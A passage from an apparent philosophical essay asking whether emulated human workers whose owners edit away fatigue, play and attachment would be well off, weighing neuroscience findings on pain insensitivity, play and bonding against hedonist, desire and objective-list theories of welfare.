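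Cameron has a common variant of the gene FAAH and is missing a piece of DNA nearby, in a region called FAAH-OUT. FAAH makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a chemical in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the average for four other people, and about three times as much of two related chemicals. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, made the same deletion in human kidney cells and found that it roughly halved FAAH activity.

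She has never felt the extremes of rage, dread or grief, but she can still feel milder distress, according to an extract from Ariel Levy's *New Yorker* profile that patience_limited posted as *A world without pain*. NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering* quotes the profile as saying that when something bad happens, she looks for a way to improve it but doesn't dwell on it. She didn't realise she was unusual until she was 65.

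Cameron's condition has drawbacks. Habib and colleagues report that she often smelled her own burning flesh before noticing a burn, and that severe arthritis in her hip caused her no pain. An emulation in a virtual office could not get burns or arthritis. But Cameron also forgets words mid-sentence and misplaces her keys. Raising anandamide has impaired short-term memory in animals, so her forgetfulness may have the same cause as her calm. An emulated accountant with this edit might be cheerful but make more mistakes, and her owner might reverse the edit.

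A more precise edit might spare her memory and avoid the unintended effects of drugs that block FAAH. None of these drugs had entered clinical use by 2023, according to Mikaeili and colleagues, and one caused a fatal brain condition in a trial because it also acted on other targets.

Cameron's case is good evidence that someone can live a full life with very little anxiety. But she is only one person, and researchers can't be sure how much of her temperament comes from these mutations. Like natural short sleepers, she has had them since before birth, so a sudden edit to an adult might work differently. Her case is also better evidence about reducing bad feelings than about adding good ones.

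### When would she be better off?

An edit for flow would be most likely to benefit the accountant if it made flow easier to enter but no harder to leave. She would also need honest feedback, some time each day to think about her life, and friends to see after work. The benefit would depend largely on whether her owner then gave her longer hours.

Suppose she works eight hours a day and has six free hours. Her liking for an hour of ordinary invoices is 2 and for a free hour is 5, so her daily total is 46. If the edit raises her liking for invoices to 4, her total rises to 62. But if her owner then has her work all 14 hours, it falls to 56. A hedonist would still prefer this life to her original one, though not to the edited life with free evenings. An objective-list theorist might prefer the original life, because it gave her time for her friends.

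A raised mood would benefit an emulated worker if it left her memory and judgement intact, and if bad news still got her attention. She should also feel it as much in her free time as at work. Her owner has a reason to ignore this last condition, because a worker who feels wonderful only at her desk will want to stay there.

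## Play and social attachment

An owner who wants an emulated accountant to keep working might try to remove whatever draws her away from work. That could include play, such as an evening of cards, and attachment, such as her love for her sister.

### What counts as play or attachment

The ethologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria for play, which Hanson quotes in *Play Will Persist*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Play doesn't fully serve the behaviour's normal purpose. It is voluntary or enjoyable, and it differs in form or timing from the serious version. Animals repeat it for at least part of their lives, and they start it only when they are fairly safe. Wrestling puppies meet all five criteria, and an accountant who regularly competes with a colleague for fun to find the silliest expense claim does too.

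Attachment is a lasting bond with a particular individual whose absence causes distress. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* describes attachment in prairie voles, small rodents that form long-term pairs. Partners seek each other's company, attack strangers and become very distressed when separated.

A person can be sociable or cooperative without being attached to anyone. If the owner replaces the accountant's deskmate with an equally friendly stranger, an accountant who is merely sociable will enjoy the newcomer's company just as much, and one who is merely cooperative will go on sharing her files, but one who was attached to her deskmate will miss him. An owner would want to keep her sociable and cooperative, because most jobs involve other people, but he might see no use in her missing anyone.

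### The case for removing them

Play and friendship take time that an emulated accountant could spend on invoices. Grief can disrupt her work for months. Her loyalties may also conflict with her owner's aims, for example if she discovers that a friend has been stealing from the company.

Copying would make attachment harder to satisfy. If a thousand copies of the accountant each want to phone her sister for half an hour a week, the sister would have to spend 500 hours a week on the phone, but a week has only 168. If the copies run at a thousand times the sister's speed, a weekly call would come about once every 19 years of their time. Removing the attachment might then seem kind as well as profitable, although the owner could instead scan the sister, if she agreed, and copy the two together.

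In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala fears that competition would strip traits such as play and social attachment from minds that can be altered. He compares this to an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a new dish, and repeated the process. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

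The RNA lost the parts that no longer helped it multiply. An emulated worker has to do a job in addition to being copied, so the comparison supports Sotala's fear only if play and attachment don't help with the job.

### Hanson's case that play would survive

Hanson thinks play is useful enough to survive in an economy of emulations. Foragers and farmers played even though they lived near subsistence, and so do many animals, including birds, turtles, fish and some invertebrates. Play uses an estimated 2% to 15% of young animals' daily calories and can distract them from danger. One researcher saw southern sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26, of which 22 had been playing just beforehand. Evolution would probably have eliminated a habit with these drawbacks if it brought no benefit.

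He suggests that play helps animals practise familiar skills and discover new ones. It also helps people build trust, show loyalty, establish status and hint at things they would rather not say outright. Emulations would need to do all this too, so he expects them to play nearly as much as people typically have, at least early on.

The seal figures don't show how dangerous play is, because we don't know how much of their time in the water the pups spent playing. A bigger problem is that, according to passages Hanson quotes, many groups of animals have lost play or now do less of it, and playful animals tend to have adequate or abundant food. Hanson also notes that play stops during starvation. So animals may play when they have resources to spare, and an owner might decide that his workers don't have enough to spare for play.

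Play also seems most useful to the young. In Medical Xpress (2023), the neuroscientist Michael Brecht describes play as self-training and says it seems to serve "growing brains". An emulated accountant has already grown up and learned her job. Even if she needed to play to learn a new job, her owner could train her once and then copy her. An hour of play a day for a year, divided among a thousand copies, is about 22 minutes per copy.

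This objection applies mainly to practice. Fraudsters keep inventing methods, so an accountant who likes to play with the figures may notice something a more dutiful colleague would miss. New colleagues also must learn to trust each other, unless the owner copies a whole team that already does. Hanson's argument therefore gives owners a good reason to allow some play in creative jobs and new teams, but little reason to allow it in routine invoice checking.

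Hanson expects emulations to spend most of their time working. In *Work, Play Extremes*, also on Overcoming Bias, he says he isn't thrilled about this and that the main loss would be the fun they didn't have. He is more afraid of a world devoted to play, where people absorbed in games and drugs might stop investing or having children. But that fear doesn't justify removing play from workers who already have very little of it.

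### Play as a way of showing off

Play might also survive because it shows what a person is like, a possibility Bostrom discusses in the same paper as All-Work-And-No-Fun. Only a healthy peacock can grow and maintain an extravagant tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health. People may dance, tell jokes and throw parties partly for similar reasons. If the accountant makes a new client laugh, the client learns that she is quick-witted, which is hard to fake.

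Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a way for emulations to display their qualities. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but emulations would reproduce by copying. They might also have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and an auditor might be able to inspect an emulation's mind directly. The displays that survived might also not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth at ceremonies.

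His point about auditing is especially strong for emulated workers who are owned, because an owner can test a copy of the worker on any task. Emulations that owned themselves might not let strangers inspect their minds, and would then have more use for jokes and parties as ways to learn about each other.

### Where play comes from in a rat

Rats can play without a cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and planning. Jaak Panksepp's group showed this in 1994 by removing the cortex from newborn rats, and Sergio and Vivien Pellis had studied play fighting in similar rats in 1992. So the drive to play must come largely from deeper regions.

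Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*, studied the lateral periaqueductal gray, a region in the midbrain. They tickled young rats, let them chase a person's hand, and recorded the high-pitched calls that rats make when they seem to be enjoying themselves. In four rats, they injected the region with a drug that quietens neurons. These rats then called less when tickled, and played the chasing game less, than after an injection of salt water. They still made some calls when tickled strongly on the belly, so they had not lost the ability to call.

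The researchers also recorded from 85 neurons in the region. Some fired strongly during both tickling and play, and most of these were in the lateral columns, which run along the region's sides. These neurons fired less when the researchers tickled the rats on a high, brightly lit platform, which makes rats anxious. When the researchers used light to silence the lateral columns, the rats played less with other rats.

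The evidence that the region matters for play is fairly good because several methods gave consistent results, but the samples were tiny. Only three rats had their lateral columns silenced during play with other rats, and one of the two statistical tests of that result did not reach significance. A second drug also affected the rats' movements, which could have reduced their play by itself.

Silencing the same region in an emulation would do more than stop her playing cards. According to *The integrated brain network that controls respiration*, the region also helps to control defensive and sexual behaviour, pain, crying and laughter. A narrower edit could target only the neurons that are active in play, but in rats those neurons also fired just before the animals called, so the accountant might stop laughing too. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* reports that the region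 is active when people laugh at being tickled, but that researchers know very little about how the human brain produces the ticklish sensation.

In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, rats that grew up with less play responded to tickling as positively as other rats did. Together with earlier studies of play deprivation, this suggests that rats can enjoy playful contact without much practice but may need early play to learn to read and respond to a partner. The accountant was scanned after childhood, so she would already have such skills. These experiments don't show whether she would keep them through thirty years without play.

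### Opioids and the comfort of company

According to the brain opioid theory of attachment, being with loved ones releases opioids in the brain, which produce contentment, and separation hurts partly because opioid activity falls. *Opioids and social bonding* (Inagaki, Ray and colleagues, 2016) describes some of the animal evidence. When researchers gave chicks a drug that blocks opioids, the chicks made more distress calls, even in a group. Morphine, an opioid, reduced the calls of separated chicks. Lambs normally prefer their own mother to an unfamiliar ewe, but the opioid blocker naltrexone eliminated this preference.

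In 2004, Moles and colleagues studied mouse pups born without the μ-opioid receptor, the main target of morphine. Scientific American reported that these pups made fewer distress calls than usual when separated from their mothers. They also showed no preference for bedding that smelled of their mother. Fewer calls don't necessarily mean less distress. *Erratic Maternal Care Induces Avoidant-Like Attachment Deficits in a Mouse Model* found a similar drop in pups with unreliable mothers, and suggests that those pups may have been less upset or less motivated to call. But the bedding result makes it more likely that the pups without the receptor were less attached.

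Upbringing can partly make up for the missing receptor. *Early Social Enrichment Improves Social Motivation and Skills in a Monogenic Mouse Model of Autism* reports that when some of these pups were raised with two mothers instead of one, the smell of home calmed them as it calms ordinary pups.

Losing this kind of comfort as an adult could be much worse than never having had it. The mouse pups never had the receptor, so they may never have learned to find their mothers comforting. The chicks had working receptors until the drug blocked them, and then they became distressed in company. The accountant, who has loved her sister for decades, seems more like the chicks. Blocking her opioid receptors might leave her lonely even in company, rather than free of the need for other people.

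Inagaki and colleagues tested the theory on 31 healthy people, who took naltrexone for four days and a placebo for another four, with ten days between the two periods. On the last day of each period, they read affectionate messages from friends and relatives, such as "I love you for being you". They felt less connected to others on naltrexone, both in the laboratory and in the reports they filled in each evening. The laboratory effect appeared only on the second visit, perhaps because almost everyone gave very high ratings on the first, when the messages were a surprise.

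A larger experiment found a weaker effect on feelings. In *Naltrexone alters responses to social and physical warmth*, Inagaki, Hazlett and Andreescu (2019) gave 80 people either a single dose of naltrexone or a placebo. The drug reduced the response to loved ones' messages in two brain regions, one of them involved in reward. People given naltrexone also reported feeling less connected, but this difference could have been due to chance.

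Blocking opioids can even make contact more appealing. *Touch Perception Altered by Chronic Pain and by Opioid Blockade* reports that another opioid blocker made gentle touch about 10% more pleasant for healthy people. It also cites a study in which female monkeys asked for 50% more grooming after taking the same drug. An owner who blocked the accountant's opioids to keep her at work might therefore cause her to phone her sister more often.

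### Voles that bond without oxytocin receptors

In earlier experiments, prairie voles given oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in the brain, formed bonds more readily, and drugs that block the oxytocin receptor prevented bonding. These results could make oxytocin seem a more precise target.

*Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three lines of voles bred without working oxytocin receptors. After a week of living with a mate, these voles still spent more time huddling with their partner than with a stranger. Mothers also nursed some of their pups, which mice without the receptor can't do, but fewer pups survived and the survivors weighed less.

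The drugs in the earlier experiments may also have affected other receptors, or voles that develop without the oxytocin receptor may come to rely on something else. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or in vasopressin, a related hormone, but couldn't rule out other kinds of compensation. Researchers haven't settled whether bonding needs oxytocin. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, says the result casts doubt on the need for it, while *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, from the same year, still describes bonding as relying on it.

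An edit to the accountant would be more like the drug experiments, because her brain would have developed with the receptor. The edit's effect might fade, as with other changes to receptors, so that she stopped missing her sister in March but missed her again by June. Most of these experiments tested whether voles could form a new bond, so an edit that kept her from growing attached to new colleagues might not change her love for her sister.

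### Removing a bond or adding one

An engineer would therefore have trouble removing attachment permanently and without side effects. Opioids also relieve pain and increase liking in the brain's hedonic hotspots, so a broad edit to the opioid system could reduce the accountant's enjoyment of food and music as well as of her sister's company. If other systems can take over from oxytocin, the effect of editing its receptor might not last. A more precise edit might avoid both problems, but nobody knows which cells it would have to change.

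A hedonist would accept an emulation's loss of attachment to her sister only if the grief it spared her outweighed the pleasure she lost, and a broad edit would make that less likely. A desire theorist would also consider the emulation's desire for her sister to be well and happy, which is more than a desire to stop worrying about her.

The owner also has cheaper options. He could select people with few close ties, or use copies that don't run long enough to make new friends. He could also copy friends together, which would preserve the trust between them.

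An engineer might even prefer to add an attachment. Oxytocin can help voles bond, so he might look for an edit that would make an emulated accountant devoted to her manager. Her loyalties would support her owner's aims, and she could feel real affection and enjoy her manager's company. But she would suffer if anyone separated them, and her owner could threaten to do so to make her work longer hours.

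## Is the contented engineered worker well off?

Suppose an owner makes every edit he wants, and they all work. The accountant becomes an auditor who loves auditing and never tires. She has no friends and doesn't miss having any. When people ask, she says she is happy, and she means it. Bostrom writes in a footnote that even if all emulated workers were constantly pleased with their condition, the outcome might still be deeply objectionable on other grounds.

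The auditor's life might also be going badly for her even though she is happy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person. Her work may be good for shareholders, and catching fraudsters may be morally good, but neither shows that her life is good for her.

### Hedonism and the experience machine

For a hedonist, the auditor's life goes very well, because it contains a great deal of pleasure and almost no suffering.

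The claim that the engineered auditor enjoys her work needs checking, because an edit that increased only her desire to work would also make her eager. If she does enjoy it, a critic who denies that she is well off must also deny that pleasure and suffering are all that matter for welfare.

One reason to deny that the contented engineered worker is well off comes from a thought experiment about very long lives of mild pleasure. A soul in heaven can have either eighty years as a fulfilled human or a life of any length as an oyster with faint pleasures. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, so on his view a long enough oyster life would be better. Yet many people say they would never choose it.

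Emulations make this example less fanciful. Suppose an ordinary person gets 4 units of pleasure in each of 16 waking hours, or 64 a day, while a sleepless auditor gets half a unit in each of 24 hours, or 12 a day. The auditor needs about 427 years to match the pleasure in eighty years of the ordinary life. Running at a thousand times human speed, she would match it in about five months.

John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that we should trust the choices of people who have experienced both kinds. His critics have long replied that if one pleasure is better because it is nobler rather than more pleasant, something besides pleasure makes a life better.

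The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and you won't remember plugging in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a survey in which 84% of people refused to connect. Philosophers often concluded that contact with reality must matter in itself, since this seemed to best explain the refusals.

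People may instead refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, argues for this by reversing the story. He told people that their lives so far had been simulated and asked whether they wanted to leave. In one version, only 13% chose reality. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, thinks the reversed stories are biased too. He asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine and had enjoyed herself most there, and 55% chose the machine.

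Many of those who refused Nozick's original offer also seem to have ignored its terms. Weijers found that about a third of them worried about problems the scenario rules out, such as the machine breaking down. Others mentioned responsibilities to other people, which are good reasons to refuse but have little to do with their own well-being. The refusals are therefore much weaker evidence against hedonism than philosophers once thought, although a 55% vote for the machine is hardly evidence that hedonism is true.

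The auditor's invoices are real, and so is the fraud she finds, so she isn't in an experience machine. Her case is closer to the pill that Hindriks and Douven used in place of the machine, which changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. With the pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill poses a different choice, between pleasure and feelings that suit the situation. The auditor's delight in her eight-thousandth invoice may not suit the invoice, but only about half of the people surveyed minded such a mismatch enough to turn down the pill.

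Some philosophers now prefer to compare two lives with exactly the same pleasures, such as those of two equally happy auditors, one with friends and one without. Almost anyone would choose the life with friends. Even someone almost certain that hedonism is true should choose it, because friends might matter and, in this comparison, having them doesn't reduce happiness. Asking how much happiness we would give up to have friends would therefore be more revealing.

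### A life of fulfilled desires

Desire theory also seems to imply that the auditor is well off. She mainly wants to audit, her owner gives her plenty of audits, and she has no desire for friends that could go unfulfilled.

Desire theories became popular partly because economists could observe choices more easily than they could measure pleasure, but a person's choices don't show whether fulfilling her desires does her any good. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. The drug is free and always available, and missing a dose causes severe suffering. Someone who takes it fulfils 365 extra strong desires a year. If more fulfilled desires always made a life better, she would have a reason to become addicted. An owner could do something similar to the auditor by making her crave every invoice and then sending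 her thousands of them.

A desire theorist can reply that desires about the shape of one's whole life should take priority. Most people don't want to be addicts, so Parfit's drug would be bad for them. The same reply works for a worker who resents her own urge to keep working, but not for the auditor, because she wants a whole life of auditing.

Perhaps the auditor's desires count only if she would still have them knowing all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what those lives are like. He might have been better off leaving. If the auditor has no idea what friendship is like, her preference for auditing may be just as badly informed.

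But the auditor may be fully informed. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her. Others think the example shows that the desire theory is flawed. The auditor's work is more interesting than counting grass and more useful to other people, but according to a desire theory, neither makes her better off unless she cares about it.

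On this theory, giving her a friend she doesn't want also does her no good, even if she would want one after learning more, because only fulfilling desires she actually has can benefit her. More knowledge might show that her love of auditing is misguided, but it wouldn't by itself make anything else good for her.

Aristotle thought that we desire things because we believe they are good. The auditor may be able to explain why auditing is worthwhile, but an engineer gave her the desire, and she may have found the reasons afterwards. Anyone who thinks that desires matter because they respond to what is good will see less value in fulfilling this desire than in fulfilling one she formed by noticing what auditing is like.

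### Are her preferences adaptive?

An adaptive preference is one a person forms in response to her circumstances, typically by scaling back her desires to what she can get. The philosopher Jon Elster's example is the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, this happens unconsciously and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. His account describes how the preference forms but leaves open whether the grapes would be good for the fox.

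The auditor is quite different from the fox, who gave up on the grapes because he couldn't reach them and might want them again if somebody lowered them. Friendly colleagues may be sitting at the next desk, so her lack of interest in friendship doesn't come from a lack of opportunity, and more chances to make friends wouldn't change it.

In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey distinguishes Elster's complaint that adaptive preferences are not autonomous from a criticism by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Sen and Nussbaum worry that people who have been deprived for long enough may expect so little that their contentment is a poor guide to how well off they are. This criticism fits the auditor better, because she would be just as happy if her owner cancelled her evenings off. Her happiness therefore can't show whether he is treating her well.

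The philosopher Serene Khader has criticised all three. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she denies that adaptive preferences have to be irrational or unconscious, or that the people who hold them lack autonomy. Outsiders often mistake a sensible choice between bad options for a preference. A woman may risk HIV infection rather than anger her husband because she would otherwise lose her income and safety, not because she thinks little of herself. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Khader argues that even people who do have adaptive preferences usually fail to want what is good for them in only some parts of their lives.

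Her criticism is a useful warning about unedited emulations. One who works fourteen hours a day because she can't otherwise afford to keep running may seem to love her job, but concluding that her values were distorted would insult her. She needs cheaper computing. The auditor is different because her owner changed her desires rather than her options.

Khader's own definition doesn't fit the auditor well either. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and might be one the person could be persuaded to change after examining it in better conditions. If the edit is thorough, nobody could persuade the auditor to change her preference, so it wouldn't count as adaptive. That seems the wrong result, since a preference doesn't become less worrying when an engineer makes it permanent.

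Khader argues partly from the harm of treating oppressed people as though they lacked autonomy. The reviewer also objects that how we should treat people doesn't settle whether their preferences are their own. This applies to the auditor, since it might be wrong to restore her old desires by force even if her present ones are not her own.

### What would be missing from her life?

On an objective-list theory, the auditor's life lacks at least two important goods, friendship and play. This counts against her being well off, even though she wants neither.

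How badly off the auditor is depends on which goods are on the list. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The auditor has plenty of positive emotion, engagement and accomplishment, and her work may also be meaningful, especially if she recovers stolen pensions. She clearly lacks only relationships. Her life would look much poorer on a list that also included play, love, art and varied experience.

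Philosophers also disagree about what puts something on the list. Perfectionists say a good life develops human nature, so the edits would be bad for her if humans are social by nature. But human nature may not be the right standard for a mind that an engineer has changed. Others think the items have nothing in common except that each is good for people.

Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a theory could be both elitist and true. Someone can also think that friendship would be good for the auditor without thinking that anyone may force it on her. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, argues that a list of goods can allow for many kinds of good life. Such a list could therefore count a happy hermit, or an auditor with two friends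 and no hobbies, as well off. It is less clear that it could count an auditor with no friends at all as well off.

A harder objection is that something good for a person should be able to move her. Suppose a kind colleague takes the auditor to lunch every Tuesday, and the auditor is polite but feels nothing and thinks about invoices. It is hard to believe the lunches make her life better. Some philosophers therefore accept a resonance constraint, on which something benefits a person only if she has a favourable attitude towards it, or would have one under suitable conditions, such as being better informed.

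A hybrid theory can meet this requirement by counting friendship as good for people only when they also enjoy it or want it. The lunches then don't benefit the auditor. But the edit can still count as a loss for her, because she can no longer benefit from friendship as she once could. This seems to me the best version of the objection to her life, since it doesn't assume that she would benefit from company she neither enjoys nor wants.

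### Happiness that is informed and her own

*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* points out that the usual three theories leave out a fourth. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, connects welfare with being satisfied with one's life, but only if the satisfaction is authentic. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains that this involves two requirements.

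Happiness counts as welfare only if the person is informed and autonomous. A businessman may die happy because he doesn't know that his wife cheated on him and his partner robbed him. His happiness doesn't count as welfare if learning the truth would have changed his view of his life. Autonomy requires that the person's satisfaction not result from indoctrination, exploitation or anything similar. Sumner's examples of people who lack autonomy include a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife who have never had the chance to form their own values.

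The auditor could easily pass the test of information. Her owner could tell her about every edit, and she might not mind and go back to work. Sumner says there is no right answer to how people should react to such news, so her reaction is up to her. *Authentic Happiness* (2010) argues that his conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism. The auditor's case illustrates the problem, because the edits may be the reason she doesn't mind them.

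Whether she is well off therefore depends on the autonomy requirement. If an edit is like indoctrination, her happiness doesn't count as welfare. Petersen notes that Sumner never fully defines autonomy, so there is no firm answer under his theory until somebody decides whether an edit is more like brainwashing or an ordinary upbringing.

Sumner's theory also seems to imply, awkwardly, that a more drastic edit would make the auditor better off than a milder one. He applies his requirements only to those able to meet them, so that animals and small children can have welfare too. If an engineer removed the auditor's ability to reflect on her life, her contentment would apparently count in full.

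Petersen objects to the information requirement with a different case. A man points a toy gun at you, which you think is real, counts to ten and walks away. Your terror rested on a false belief, so on Sumner's theory it didn't reduce your welfare. That is hard to accept, because an owner who frightened the auditor with a false threat of deletion would surely have made those minutes worse for her. Perhaps false beliefs or manipulation reduce the value of happiness without removing all of it.

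### Losing friends and never having had them

Whether the edits harmed the auditor also depends on what her life would have been like without them. If she would have worked the same long hours while tired and bored, with no time for her friends, the edits may have improved a bad life. But they may have deprived her of a good life if she would otherwise have had her evenings free.

The timing of the edits also matters. The engineer may have edited an accountant who had been running for years and loved her sister. Or he may have edited a saved file before starting it, so that this copy never loved anyone. The copy might still remember the sister, but only as we remember a character in a novel.

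In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes how well off a being is from whether it is unfortunate. A happy dog is less well off than most people, but we don't pity it for being unable to discuss books. If a stroke left Bertrand Russell as contented as the dog, he would be terribly unfortunate, even though he and the dog might be equally well off.

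McMahan proposes that we explain this by comparing a being's well-being with what its own highest capacities made possible, including those it had the potential to develop but never did. He rejects a comparison with what is normal for its species. To show why, he imagines a chimpanzee with the mind of a ten-year-old child, whose keepers drug it until its mental life is like that of any other chimpanzee. It is then normal for its species and perfectly contented, yet it seems unfortunate.

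The accountant whose friendships an engineer edited away is much like the drugged chimpanzee. But McMahan's proposal doesn't prove that she is unfortunate, because we still need a theory of welfare to measure her well-being. If hedonism is true and she is happier than she has ever been, she doesn't fall short of anything, but she falls far short if friendship is good for her in itself.

Whether the copy that started out edited is unfortunate depends on whether she ever had the potential for friendship. McMahan thinks it is worse to lose a capacity than to lose only the potential for it, so the copy would be less unfortunate than the accountant who lost her friends. He admits he can't say exactly what counts as potential. Giving someone a chemical her brain lacks seems to awaken an ability that was already there, while grafting on new brain tissue seems to add one. If every possible improvement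 counted as potential, we would all be unfortunate for not being cleverer.

The first kind of case is like an engineer turning down a parameter, and the second is like him deleting a circuit. But in software, both changes are equally easy to reverse if he has the original file. Since that file contained everything needed for friendship until he altered it, it seems reasonable to judge the copy's life against what the file made possible. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a mind designed from scratch without any capacity for attachment.

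### Could the edit be bad for nobody?

Someone might object that the copy has nothing to complain about, because without the edit she would never have existed. This is a version of Parfit's non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains it with parents who could have waited until they were better prepared to raise a child. Had they waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. If their actual child's life is worth living, their haste hasn't made her worse off. Yet many people feel they should have waited, which conflicts with the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone".

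An owner faces the same problem when he chooses whom to run. If he runs a solitary person's file instead of a sociable person's, the solitary worker can't say that he should have made her sociable, because the alternative was to run somebody else. Editing a single file is different. If the edit is small, it seems natural to say that the same worker could have started without it, and that a harmful edit leaves her worse off.

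A deep edit is harder to classify. Heyd, in *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem*, extends the problem to a person's "biographical identity" and argues that people do nothing wrong by raising a child under one such identity when another would have been more advantageous. If the same holds for emulations, an owner could avoid blame by editing one so extensively that it had a different life story. This conclusion is unattractive even for a new copy, and it would be worse for an accountant who is already running, because an edit deep enough to replace her might amount to killing her.

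Many philosophers respond to the non-identity problem by arguing that an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone in particular. They might add up everyone's well-being and prefer the larger total. This is risky when minds are easy to copy. Suppose a computer can run either 1,000 accountants whose lives are worth 60 units each or 10,000 simpler auditors whose lives are worth 7 each. The auditors have the larger total, 70,000 to 60,000, although each auditor's life is much worse. Parfit called an extreme version of this result the repugnant conclusion.

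In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) suggested that coming into existence can benefit someone. On this view, an owner who starts a worker with a life worth 7 benefits her, but much less than he could have benefited another worker with a life worth 60. This would explain what is wrong with his choice without implying that the first worker is worse off than she would have been. Her life is still worth 7, so she may be glad to be alive. Parfit's suggestion doesn't settle whether it is wrong to design a worker who is glad to serve.

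### Six edits compared

The table compares the life of an accountant who is already running, has friends and works an eight-hour day before and after a single edit. The comparison assumes that the edit works as intended and that her hours stay the same.

| Edit | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatigue | Better, if the weariness she avoids outweighs the pleasure of resting | Better, if she has more energy for what she wants to do | Better, if she spends the energy on friends or learning |
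| No boredom | Better at first, but she may never look for work she would love | No better if she still wants a change and can't have one; unclear if she has lost the desire | Worse, if she stops learning and trying new things |
| More wanting for work | Worse, if she gives up things she enjoys more | Worse, if her urges defeat her plans for her life | Worse, because work crowds out friendship and play |
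| Blunted distress | Better if only distress falls; worse if she loses more pleasure than suffering | Worse, if she stops pursuing things she cares about | Worse, if she can no longer share a friend's sorrow |
| Permanent flow | Better, if being absorbed is pleasant for her | Worse, if she wanted time to think or to be with her family | Mixed, because she gains skill but loses time for reflection and friends |
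| No attachment | Worse, unless it spares her more grief than the pleasure it costs | Worse, if her earlier desires for her friends still count | Worse, because she loses friendship whether or not she misses it |

An owner who makes several edits can change these results, because one edit may remove the desires that another would have frustrated. Suppose each hour of work fulfils 2 units of the accountant's desires and each of her six free hours fulfils 5. If an engineer removes her attachments, a free hour might fulfil only 1, so she loses 24 units a day. If her owner then makes her work during those six hours, she gains 6 units and may even thank him. Someone who considered only the longer hours would approve of them, but the two changes together leave her 18 units a day worse off.

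## Authenticity and autonomy

Someone can accept that an edited accountant is happy and still feel that her happiness is somehow false. Three different objections are behind this feeling. Her mood may not suit her life, because her job gives her little reason to be so delighted with it. The edit may have replaced her true self with a different personality. Or her owner may have made the edit for his own purposes rather than hers.

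An edit can be open to one of these objections and not the others. If the accountant chose to become cheerful, nobody imposed the change on her, but her cheerfulness may still be out of proportion to her work. If her owner secretly removed a groundless terror of spreadsheets, her new calm would be warranted and she might feel more like herself, but he would still have edited her mind without asking her.

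### Does her mood fit her life?

Much of the debate about authenticity began with antidepressants. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described patients who recovered on the drug and also became more confident and sociable than they had ever been. The philosopher Carl Elliott worried that such drugs might suppress a sound judgement. He imagined an accountant in an Illinois suburb who looks at his house and his lawnmower and wonders whether this is all there is. Prozac might cheer him up, but if his life really is empty, he has good reason to feel alienated from it. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, similarly feared that drugs could separate happiness from the achievements and relationships that normally give people reason to be happy.

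It isn't obvious, though, how someone should feel about invoices. Petersen (2007) points out in *The ethics of robot servitude* that many human tastes are arbitrary. We enjoy tea, and a robot that loved clean laundry might find this as odd as we find its love of laundry. If he is right, an accountant who loves invoices isn't making a mistake.

Contentment with mistreatment is harder to defend. If an emulated worker's owner cancels her evenings off and she feels only gratitude, her gratitude doesn't fit what he has done. Bales (2024) suggests in *Against Willing Servitude* that making someone happy about her own servitude might even harm her further, because happiness is the wrong reaction to losing control of one's life.

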